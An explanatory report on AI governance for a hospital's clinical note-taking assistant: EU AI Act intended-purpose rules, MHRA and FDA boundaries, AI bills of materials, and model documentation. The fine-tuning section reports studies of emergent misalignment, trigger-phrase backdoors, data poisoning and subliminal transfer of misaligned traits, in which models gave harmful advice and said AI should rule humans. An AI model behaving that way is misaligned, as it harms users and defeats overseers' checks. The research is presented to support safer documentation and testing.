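It is less clear whether the hospital has modified the purpose. Article 3 defines the purpose by what the provider intends and writes, which the hospital cannot change. But Article 25 presumably covers a deployer that adopts a new purpose for the system in its own work, since the article would be nearly pointless if only the provider could change the purpose. A medical director who tells clinicians to consult the assistant about unexplained symptoms has adopted a new purpose, but three doctors who type questions without any manager's knowledge may not have.

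CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* raises the same problem with an office tool. Suppose Microsoft forbids customers to use Copilot for filtering job applications, but an employee screens CVs with it anyway. Scannell, a William Fry lawyer quoted in the article, thinks the rule could be a "massive time bomb" because companies may become providers of high-risk systems without realising it.

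One can argue that the employer should be held responsible. The Act defines a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority", which covers what employees do at work, and a more lenient rule would reward employers for not checking how employees use the system. But "modify the intended purpose" suggests a decision, and the Act already has the term "misuse" for what a few people do against the rules. For a handful of unapproved requests, the argument against holding the employer responsible looks stronger to a lay reader. It weakens once the managers have known for months that two departments rely on the lists.

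If the hospital becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. If the assistant's provider has done so, a hospital that still used the assistant for diagnosis would have a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the information it needed to meet them. The hospital would do better to buy a product certified for diagnosis.

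An exclusion in the small print may not protect the provider either. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft to mean that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, and that its instructions, advertising and technical documents must also describe the intended use. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* adds that classification depends partly on how the provider presents the system on the market. If the assistant's provider excluded diagnosis in its contract but advertised a "second pair of eyes for every clinic", it would have a weak case for avoiding the high-risk category.

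None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law firm CMS names medical devices among those products, so August 2028 is the relevant date for the assistant's diagnoses. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a later deadline, August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Under the Act, that deadline covers systems already on the market when the new rules begin to apply.

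The postponement gives the hospital less freedom than it seems to, because medical device law already applies and has a similar rule. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities.

### TORTUS and Numan at the MHRA workshop

In Britain, a product's stated purpose helps to determine whether it is a medical device. On 5 February 2026, the MHRA discussed this with companies, clinicians, academics and patient representatives at a workshop of its AI Airlock, a programme that examines how regulation works for real AI products. According to a notice in the workshop report, the report is not an MHRA policy position. It records the delegates' views and is not binding.

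One of the products was the scribe TORTUS. The delegates tried to find the point at which it would go from documenting to supporting clinical decisions, which would probably move it out of the lowest risk class. They noted that scribes have no established standards for comparison, and that errors become more serious as a scribe connects more closely with the patient record. They also described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians stop checking a scribe's notes because the notes have been accurate so far. If that happened, the strong statement's row on influence would be false, even though the software had not changed.

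The other product was Nu, a health coach that the digital healthcare company Numan built on a language model. Numan treats Nu as a wellness tool and plans to have it explain customers' blood test results. The delegates considered the use of personal data a key factor. They thought Nu would approach the boundary when it interpreted an individual's results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They could not tell from the current rules whether telling someone they are anaemic, or only that their iron is low, counts as a direct diagnosis.

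The delegates also listed verbs that tend to imply a medical purpose when they appear in a purpose statement: alleviate, analyse, assess, diagnose, estimate, evaluate, prescribe, reduce and screen. Words such as "disease" and "syndrome" also tend to imply a medical purpose, as do outputs about changes of dose or treatment. The delegates added that single words are not enough to decide whether a purpose is medical. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is lifestyle advice for most people, but may be medical advice for a patient on obesity medication.

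The list is useful for checking a draft statement but less useful as a legal test, because a provider can learn which verbs to avoid. An assistant that "highlights considerations relevant to the presentation" is diagnosing, even if its provider doesn't use that word.

The delegates applied a similar test to the product's output. They did not regard "You may have this disease" as medical advice, because it leaves the decision to the user, whereas "You have this disease" probably makes the product a device. This distinction is weak for software built on a language model. One line in the system prompt can add "may" to every answer, and a frightened patient, or a tired doctor with a ranked list, may still act on it.

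They were firmer about disclaimers. They thought that what a product does and the risks it poses should decide whether it is a medical device, and that neither the manufacturer's stated intent nor a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" is enough. They wanted manufacturers to build in guardrails, such as restricting answers to set uses or switching off diagnostic output in tools not meant for clinical use. They also saw that people who ran into these limits might turn to a general chatbot without them, and recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That seems unlikely to happen soon, given how many people already ask such chatbots about their health.

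They also suggested that the maker of a product close to the boundary could publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why the product is not a medical device and how the maker keeps its functions from expanding. The MHRA would not enforce the statement, but a hospital could ask for one before buying the product.

### Off-label use in American law

American law treats the doctor and the manufacturer separately. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate how doctors use lawfully marketed devices. A doctor may use such a device for any condition within a genuine doctor-patient relationship. If the FDA has cleared an AI program to detect strokes on adults' brain scans, a radiologist may run it on a fifteen-year-old's scan without asking the agency. The hospital can still forbid this, and the patient's family can sue if it goes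 wrong.

The manufacturer has less freedom, because it generally may not promote a device for a use that the FDA has not authorised. FDA regulations define intended use by the manufacturer's objective intent, and evidence of that intent can include advertising, what sales staff say, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Under a 2021 amendment, the FDA does not treat a firm as intending a new use solely because it knows that doctors use its device that way. Learning of the radiologist's habit would therefore not have changed the program's intended use, but adding a menu item for children's scans very probably would have.

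The FDA might not regulate the invented note-taker as a device. In 2016, Congress removed software for administrative tasks from the legal definition of a device, along with some software that makes recommendations to clinicians. Recommendation software is excluded only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. A list of diagnoses without reasons does not allow that review. A language model can add reasons, but they may not be what produced the list. A provider that sold the assistant for diagnosis could therefore need the FDA's permission, while a doctor who only typed the question would not.

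An American hospital would not become the assistant's manufacturer just because its clinicians had gradually started using it for diagnosis, whereas an EU hospital could eventually become its provider. The American rule lets doctors try something useful without delay. But while a doctor who prescribes a drug off-label can often look up what happened to other patients who took it, the radiologist may find nothing about how the stroke program performs on teenagers, and the rule doesn't require anyone to find out.

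### Purposes too broad to test

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. A provider can truthfully state that such a system answers questions and drafts text, but a tester could do little with that statement, because a test needs a defined set of cases to sample from.

Suppose a provider offers an assistant for 12 kinds of task, in 10 medical specialties and 5 languages, to 3 kinds of user. That makes 1,800 combinations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that serious errors affect fewer than one output in a hundred, a tester needs about 300 cases with no serious errors. This is because, if the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for *p* = 1 per cent falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. Testing each combination separately would take 540,000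 cases. A provider that offered only note-taking, in English, to doctors in the same 10 specialties would need 3,000.

Testers can save effort by treating similar combinations as one, but they then assume that the system behaves alike in all of them. If the system has a learned component, they need to test that assumption too. A single average can also hide poor performance on rare requests. If an assistant is excellent at letters, which make up most requests, and poor at drug interactions, which are rare, its overall score will be high.

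The usual remedy is to build a narrower product on the general model and state a purpose for that product, as the assistant's provider has done. This makes testing manageable, but the narrow purpose depends on the prompts and filters, as it does with the Heidi scribe.

### Stated functions and actual functionality

Ferrario asks whether ChatGPT is for answering questions, automating work, comforting someone on a bad day, or possibly all of these. He borrows three terms from the philosophy of technology to sort out such cases. A techno-function is a system's core technical operation, a use-function is what it lets its users do in practice, and a social function is the role it comes to play among people. ChatGPT's techno-function is to generate text from prompts, and its social functions may include virtual therapist. Ferrario proposes that providers document all three and list, as fully as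 they can, the uses that do not comply with the intended purpose.

The hospital assistant's techno-function is to turn speech and typed requests into text. Its use-functions are drafting notes and letters and, since some clinicians discovered it could do so, suggesting diagnoses. Its social function may be shifting from typist to colleague, which could affect how readily a junior doctor contradicts it. An ordinary purpose statement would probably omit this shift, but a tester who knew about it would want to check whether doctors defer to the assistant.

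Ferrario also uses function to decide when two systems count as the same for regulatory purposes. They must have the same techno-function, have the same requirements for working properly, such as accuracy and fairness, and currently meet those requirements to the same degree. On this account, two hospitals can run identical software and still have different systems because they need it to meet different requirements. For example, one may use the assistant to write notes, which must be faithful to the recording, while the other uses it for diagnosis, where it must find the right disease.

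The proposal is conceptual, and Ferrario does not claim to have tried it on a real product. He concedes that with generative systems the intended use is vague, changes are hard to foresee, and the paperwork could become prohibitive. Social functions are the hardest to document in advance because they arise after people have used a system for a while. He would also combine the requirements into an overall level, so strength in one could offset a temporary decline in another. A hospital should be wary of this, because producing drafts faster does not make up for including invented drugs in them.

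The workshop delegates looked first at a product's "actual functionality" and gave little weight to the paperwork. This prevents a provider from avoiding regulation through careful wording, but it covers too much if "actual functionality" means everything a product can be made to do. Almost any product built on a capable language model can suggest a diagnosis, including an airline's booking assistant, and no regulator wants to treat those as medical devices. The phrase has to mean something narrower, such as what a product does when ordinary users make expected requests. Deciding which users and requests are ordinary requires an account of what the product is for, which a good purpose statement provides.

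The hospital can use both. It can decide what to test from the strong statement, then spend an afternoon at the text box checking whether the exclusions describe the product. If the assistant lists diagnoses for anyone who rephrases the question once, "does not suggest diagnoses" is an instruction to staff and false as a description of the software. The hospital should then ask the provider to correct the statement or the product, and meanwhile assume that some of its clinicians have already obtained diagnoses this way.

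## Listing the components of a system

Suppose the hospital complains that its note-taker suggests diagnoses, and the provider replies that it has updated the filter. The hospital can't judge this reply unless it knows what the old filter was, what data the new one was trained on and which other components rely on it. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of a system's models, data and software, with the origin of each. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of ordinary programs and their origins.

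These lists are most useful when someone finds a fault in a part that many products share. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging library. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that more than 10 million software projects contained the flawed library as a hidden dependency. A company with complete lists could search them for the library's name, while companies without them had to take their programs apart to check. If somebody found malicious code in the files of a popular speech model, the hospital would want to run the same kind of search.

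### The assistant's list

"SBOM for AI" (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026), voluntary guidance published in May 2026, sets out the minimum contents for a list of an AI system's components. These fall into seven groups: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. The entry for a model should give its version, producer, licence, training methods and known limitations, and the models it derives from. The entry for a dataset should give its source, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, and whether it is sensitive.

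The easiest way to start a list is to follow one consultation from the microphone to the patient's record and write down every component that handles it. The next step is to ask each supplier what went into its component. The assistant's list might look like this, though the details here are invented.

| Component and version | Supplier | Parent model | Data | Licence | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
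| Speech recogniser 3.2 | Provider | An open speech model, version 2 | 4,000 hours of clinic recordings | Open licence for the parent | Language model |
| Language model, May release, third fine-tuning | A model company; the provider ordered the fine-tuning | The company's general model, May release | Original training data: withheld. Fine-tuning: 12,000 approved notes, most of them drafted by the assistant's previous version | Commercial terms | Output filter |
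| System prompt 41 | Provider | None | None | Provider's own | Language model |
| Search model 1.0 | Unknown publisher; the provider downloaded it from a public website | Unknown | Unknown | None stated | Retrieval index |
| Retrieval index, rebuilt nightly | Hospital | None | Earlier letters, local templates | Hospital's own | Language model |
| Output filter 7 | Provider | A small open language model, version 1.1 | 9,000 drafts that the provider's staff labelled | Open licence for the parent | Record-system link |
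| Record-system link 5.1 | Provider | None | None | Open-source libraries, on a separate list | Patient record |

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The provider rents its language model from the model company, so it can order fine-tuning but never holds the weights.

Some information is missing from the table because it is unknown, and some because it is withheld. Nobody at the provider knows the search model's parent because the publisher never named one. The model company knows what its general model was trained on but has chosen not to disclose it. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency and seventeen domestic and foreign partners, asks list writers to mark which missing information is unknown and which is withheld. The hospital can ask the model company for more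 information under a confidentiality agreement, but for the search model it would do better to ask the provider for a replacement.

The last column shows how far a change can spread. If the provider replaces the speech recogniser, the language model receives different transcripts, the filter receives different drafts, and different notes reach the patient record. Software lists usually record dependencies in the other direction, from a product down to its parts, but a program can reverse the links.

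The G7 elements have no separate entry for a system prompt, and CISA lets authors leave out non-code files, although they may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. A provider could therefore leave out the prompt and still follow both documents. The hospital should insist on an entry for the prompt with a version number.

Every release needs a new list. CISA acknowledges that this is difficult for software that, like the assistant, runs on the supplier's own servers, because the supplier may change it so often that the lists overwhelm both supplier and customer. The supplier could instead keep the current list at a fixed web address and save a dated copy whenever something changes. If a patient complained in June about a note from March, the hospital could then see which model, prompt and filter had produced it.

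### CycloneDX and SPDX

The two dominant formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX dates from 2011, when companies that reused open-source code needed to track its licences. OWASP, a software security foundation, released CycloneDX in 2018 to help trace vulnerabilities. According to Zhang and colleagues, CycloneDX added fields for models and data in June 2023, and SPDX added equivalents in 2024. Both formats are now international standards. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX version 1.7.

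A CycloneDX list is a text file in which each component has a type, a name, a version and a reference label that other entries can point to. A shortened entry for the assistant's filter might be:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "output-filter",
  "version": "7",
  "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
    { "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "small-open-model", "version": "1.1" } ] },
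  "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
    "datasets": [ { "ref": "labelled-drafts-4" } ] } }
}
```

The "pedigree" field gives the parent model. The training dataset has its own entry in the file, so a search for the dataset finds every model trained on it. The format can also include a model card, a structured description of what a model is for and how well it performs.

CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives a fuller example for an imaginary text-to-speech model, listing the model's parent, its word error rate and several warnings about misuse. But the entry for the training data gives the version only as "SNAPSHOT" and has no fingerprint to confirm which copy the developers used. The entry would stay the same if they later removed a thousand recordings.

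Specialists disagree about which format suits AI better. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared both formats with the fields they wanted for security checks. SPDX 3.0 matched well on identity and evaluation, while CycloneDX 1.6 hardly matched at all. The CycloneDX example includes a parent model, datasets and performance figures, so the result probably depends on which fields are checked. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format. For the hospital, the choice of format matters much less than whether the provider fills in the fields.

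### What a signature adds

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, warn that an attacker could forge an unsigned list of components or add a malicious component to it undetected. The remedy uses hashes, which are short strings that a public formula computes from files. Changing one byte of a file produces a completely different hash. If the list gives the hash of the speech recogniser's weights, the hospital can compute the hash of the file it received and compare the two.

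To sign the list, the provider computes a hash of the whole list and transforms it with a secret key. The hospital uses the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed the list and that nobody has changed it since.

An attestation is a signed statement about something that happened, for example that a training program with hash A ran on a dataset with hash B and produced weights with hash C. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) propose linking such statements into a chain, from the training data and code through the weights to the program that runs the finished model. They argue that SPDX and CycloneDX can name a dataset and a model but do not bind them together cryptographically. Ecma International includes attestations and supporting evidence in the scope of CycloneDX 1.7, so this criticism may now apply more to how people use CycloneDX than to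 the format itself.

The checks catch tampering. Nathanson and colleagues altered a single byte in one file of a 20-billion-parameter language model, and their loading program rejected it because the hash no longer matched. But the assistant's provider reaches its language model over the internet and never receives the weights, so it can't hash them and has to trust the version name that the model company reports.

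A valid signature also doesn't make a statement true. A supplier can sign a list that omits a dataset, and Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" in their scheme does not mean "secure". They present hashes as a way to detect data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Hashes can reveal examples added after the developers recorded the dataset, but if the examples were already in it, the hash will still match. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents can plant a behaviour in models of very different sizes.

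### Full structure, little content

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined what real lists contain. They collected the records of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models, and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used an open-source tool from OWASP to gather each model's published information into a CycloneDX list and score the list's completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.31, and no list scored above 68.7.

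The tool sorts the fields into five categories, multiplies the share of fields present in each category by that category's weight, and adds up the results.

| Category | Weight | Mean share of fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts about the component | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% |

With the category means, the sum is

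20(1.00) + 20(0.40) + 20(0.8175) + 30(0.1951) + 10(0.6802) ≈ 57.0

The tool then deducts 10 or 20 per cent for missing critical fields and 5 per cent if five or more important fields are missing. The reported mean is about 95 per cent of 57.0, which suggests that nearly all the lists received the 5 per cent penalty and few received a larger one.

Much of the mean score of 54 is automatic. The four required fields are the format's name, the format's version, a serial number and the version of the list. They describe the list, so the tool can fill them in without any information about the model. In the metadata category, practically every list has the same two of the five fields, the supplier and the primary purpose. A list with the lowest share observed in every category would earn 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the 5 per cent penalty. The lowest score in the study is also 46.6, less than eight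 points below the mean.

The fields that would help a hospital are mostly empty. Only 39 per cent of the lists name a dataset, 17 per cent mention technical limitations and 10 per cent contain a safety assessment. About 27 per cent have no licence, so a company that builds on the model is unsure whether it is allowed to. The tool awards a point for including a description, even if it is only placeholder text. Nearly every list has a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 lists have one that is more than a placeholder.

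The intended-use field is empty in every list. Many model cards on Hugging Face discuss intended uses, so it is hard to believe that none of the publishers provided this information. The tool may not have copied it across, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The study therefore can't fully separate what publishers disclosed from what the tool extracted. It also leaves out private models and models available only through a company's servers, including the one behind the assistant.

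Some of the differences reflect the publishers. Among models whose lists cite a research paper, 65 per cent name a dataset, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. Of the lists with both a paper and a dataset, 49 per cent mention limitations, compared with 7 per cent of those with neither. A provider choosing between two downloadable search models could reasonably start with the one that has a paper.

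A high score isn't a reliable guide to quality either. Many of the 269 top-scoring lists describe compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. Compression usually means storing the weights less precisely, which can change the outputs a little. If the publisher of a copy reused the original's documentation, the performance figures may be those of the original model.

### Entangled parts and undeclared consumers

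Nathanson and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory designed a comprehensive AI bill of materials (AIBOM) with ten categories of information. They tried it on the laboratory's own language-model service and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions called for information that the publishers had never released, or for statements that nobody could check. They also concluded that complete documentation is not enough to understand a system's security, because a list of components does not show how they interact.

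This holds even for a tiny model with a perfect list. In the toy model w₁a + w₂b, any two weights that add up to 3 fit the training examples, and which two training produces depends on the starting weights. Because *a* and *b* are equal in every example, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so starting weights of 0 and 0 become 1.5 and 1.5, while 4 and −3 become 5 and −2. The lists for these two models would have the same data, architecture and training program, and would differ only in the hashes of the weights. Nobody can work out from a hash what a model will do.

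Changing one component of a working system can also affect the rest. A learned model mixes its inputs, so a change in one input can alter how much weight the model should give to all the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this entanglement. They summarize it as the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which they also apply to training settings and the choice of data.

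Suppose that the assistant's old speech recogniser garbled the names of medicines. The provider added a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to replace any drug name not on the hospital's list with the closest name on it. A year later, the provider installs a recogniser that hears rare drug names correctly. The old line in the prompt now replaces some of those correct names with similar-sounding common ones, which makes the notes worse even though the recogniser has improved and the prompt has not changed.

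No column in the table would reveal this problem, because it comes from what the prompt's writer assumed about the recogniser. The dependants column does show that the language model relies on both the prompt and the recogniser. If either changes, the provider should treat the whole path as changed and test the finished notes again, even if the new component passed its own tests.

Sculley and colleagues also describe undeclared consumers, which are other systems or teams that use a model's output without its owners knowing. They may read the output directly or get it later from a file or log. When the owners change the model, they can break a use they didn't know about. Wisconsin's judges were undeclared consumers when they used COMPAS scores.

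The assistant's notes go into the patient record, which many people can read. The billing office may search them for billable procedures, and a research group may train a program on them to predict which patients will return to hospital. If the provider shortens the notes by leaving out normal findings, doctors might welcome the change, but the research group's program could treat the missing findings as examinations that nobody carried out.

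The provider can't list consumers it doesn't know about. The hospital controls access to the record and can find out which accounts and programs regularly read the notes, so it should add them to its own copy of the list. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions because people under pressure tend to use whatever data is at hand.

### What fine-tuning can change

An AIBOM might describe the assistant's language model as "general model, May release, fine-tuned for clinical notes". This suggests that the fine-tuning only made the model better at writing notes. Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task.

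Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the reply contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including harmful advice and claims that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions, chosen before the test, the rate was about 6 per cent. A language model graded the answers, so the exact percentages depend partly on how it scored them.

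A control experiment showed that insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. The researchers kept the flawed replies but changed the user's requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers. The request may have mattered because the first model had learned to act as someone who deceives the user, while the second had learned to do as it was asked. Two datasets with identical code could therefore have different effects, and the list entry "6,000 coding examples" would describe either one.

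In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model was misaligned when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have missed the misalignment.

Fine-tuning on material other than code can also cause misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned smaller open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of the resulting models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. A version of the study by Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

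These experiments used training sets made up almost entirely of bad examples, which a provider that trains on doctors' approved notes is unlikely to have. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also largely reversed the effect in a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred good examples (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Even so, a bad batch can get into a training set by accident, and the resulting model may still write good notes.

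The entry "fine-tuned for clinical notes" in the assistant's list is therefore too short. The provider should record every round of fine-tuning in order, with its date, its purpose, the hash of its dataset and a description of both the requests and the replies in that dataset. If round two did damage that round three mostly repaired, no one could detect it from the parent and the finished model alone. After each round, someone should also ask the model questions unrelated to notes.

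### Training data that another model wrote

Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that checking training data by reading it can fail as a safeguard when a model wrote the data. They told one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed everything except plain numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training.

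A harmful trait also passed from teacher to student. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned by learning from insecure code, and they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10 per cent of open questions, while students of ordinary teachers gave almost none.

The trait passes from teacher to student because the two models started from the same or nearly the same weights. The transfer mostly failed when they came from different base models, which the researchers take as evidence that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode.

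The two-weight model shows roughly how this works. The teacher and student both start with weights 1 and 1, and fine-tuning moves the teacher's to 1.4 and 1.1. The student then learns to copy the teacher's answer to a single input, *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, which may be unrelated to the teacher's fine-tuning. The teacher outputs 0.3 and the student outputs 0. To close the gap, a training step raises the student's first weight and lowers its second by the same amount, say to 1.15 and 0.85. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the student is closer to the teacher overall, since the squared distance between their weights falls from 0.17 to 0.125.

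This works for any input. If *d* is the change that fine-tuning made to the teacher's weights and *x* is the input, the student's step is proportional to (d·x)x, and its component in the direction of *d* is proportional to (d·x)², which is never negative. A small step therefore moves the student closer to the teacher or leaves the distance unchanged. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks if the teacher and student start from the same weights and the steps are small.

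The effect may be fragile in practice. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. Also, the student in the original experiments learned only from the teacher's output, whereas doctors correct the assistant's notes before approving them.

The assistant's provider still has some reason to be careful. The assistant's previous version wrote most of the 12,000 fine-tuning notes, and if that version was built on the same May release, both versions started from the same weights. A reviewer could read all 12,000 notes and still miss a trait that they pass on. The "pedigree" field would not show the connection, because it records where the weights came from, not who or what wrote the training data.

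The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks for the methods used to create synthetic data. For the assistant, that entry should name the model that drafted the notes, its version and its parent, so that a program can check whether the new model has the same parent. If it does, the provider could have a model from another family draft the notes, or keep the notes and test the new version for any odd behaviour the old one was known to have.

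## Documenting data, models and systems

The component list shows the hospital that 12,000 approved notes were used to fine-tune its note-taker, but not whose consultations those were, how well the finished model handles a patient with a strong accent, or whether anyone has tested the whole assistant on a request for a diagnosis. Developers record these details in longer documents: a datasheet for a dataset, a model card for a model and a system card for a complete system.

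### What each document records

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts the datasheet from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Its questions cover why the creators made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and how they distribute and maintain it. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers. One question is whether the creators observed the data directly, obtained it from people's reports, or inferred it, for instance from a model's guesses. An honest answer for the 12,000 notes would show that the assistant's previous version drafted most of them. Other questions cover which groups of people appear in the data and whether they consented.

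The hospital could use the answers to check whether the notes came from patients like its own. Gebru and colleagues caution that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. A datasheet also describes only the examples, and two models trained on the same examples can behave differently.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a one- or two-page document about a trained model. It gives the model's version, its intended uses and users, the data and measures used to test it, and ethical concerns. It also lists out-of-scope uses, meaning related tasks that people are likely to try. One example is a warning not to use a model on texts of fewer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

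Mitchell and colleagues also want results reported for separate groups and for combinations of groups. Suppose the assistant's speech recogniser gets 4 per cent of words wrong for most patients but 30 per cent for patients over 80 with a strong regional accent. If these patients make up a twentieth of the over-80s, the error rate for all over-80s is 5.3 per cent. If they make up a tenth of everyone with the accent, the rate for that group is 6.6 per cent. Neither figure looks alarming, so the problem is visible only in separate results for patients who are both over 80 and have the accent.

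A model card can leave out a lot about the training data. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to provide this information. A model card also doesn't cover the prompt, the filter or the link to the record system, which belong in a system card.

| Document | Question it answers for the hospital | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet for the 12,000 notes | Did the examples come from patients and clinics like ours? | What the model learned from them |
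| Model card for the speech recogniser | How often does it mishear people like our patients? | What the language model does with a misheard word |
| System card for the assistant | What happens when a clinician types a request into the finished product? | Whatever the provider didn't test, and how our staff really use it |

AI companies also use the name "system card" for the reports they publish with a new general-purpose model. Such a report describes only one component of the assistant the hospital uses, so the hospital also needs a card for the assistant itself, which only the assistant's provider can write.

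### The Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5.5 dates from 22 September 2026. Anthropic released two newer models on 9 November, but according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), it still positions the Opus models for routine coding and knowledge work. A company building a note-taker would therefore be more likely to choose Opus.

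In the executive summary, Anthropic presents Opus 5.5 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 5, with gains in coding, operating a computer, mathematical and scientific reasoning, and long professional tasks. A provider might take "long professional tasks" to include clinical notes, but this general claim doesn't show that the model was tested on them.

Anthropic is more precise about limits, especially where misuse could be catastrophic. It treats the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with new ones, because weaknesses in the model's work keep it from replacing scarce experts. It also reports that Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal substances, and did worse in longer conversations about tracking and surveillance. It describes the mental health results as comparable to those of Opus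 5, so a hospital has to look up the older model's results to learn how good the new ones are.

Some of the results come from conditions that differ from ordinary use. Anthropic tested the model as an agent, carrying out tasks in software by itself, without the extra safeguards it applies in production. In these tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. This rate is useful to know in case the safeguards fail, but it doesn't measure how often Anthropic's finished product refuses such requests, let alone a product that another company builds on the model.

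Suppose the hospital's provider moved the assistant to Opus 5.5. The provider would add its own prompt, retrieval index and filter, a combination Anthropic could not have tested in advance. The hospital would have to treat garbled transcripts, interruptions and out-of-date letters in the index as untested until the provider had results for them.

### What the EU requires of model providers

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give up-to-date documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The requirement has applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they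 pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Annex XII to the Act sets the minimum contents of the documentation. They include the tasks the model is intended for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable-use policy, the architecture and size, the licence, the formats and maximum length of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. They do not include test results. A model company could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without test results, or it could supply a paragraph of general warnings and claim to have complied.

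The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to meet the duty. Its Model Documentation Form collects the required information in one template and marks whether each item is meant for downstream builders, the EU's AI Office or national authorities. Details such as the computing power and energy used in training go only to the authorities. Companies that sign the code also agree to answer builders' requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

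Article 53 gives the hospital no claim of its own, because it uses a finished system rather than building one on the model. The hospital should ask the assistant's provider for the completed form or, if that is confidential, for the entries on intended tasks and training data. If the model company didn't list clinical work among the intended tasks, the hospital would want to know why the provider thought the model suitable.

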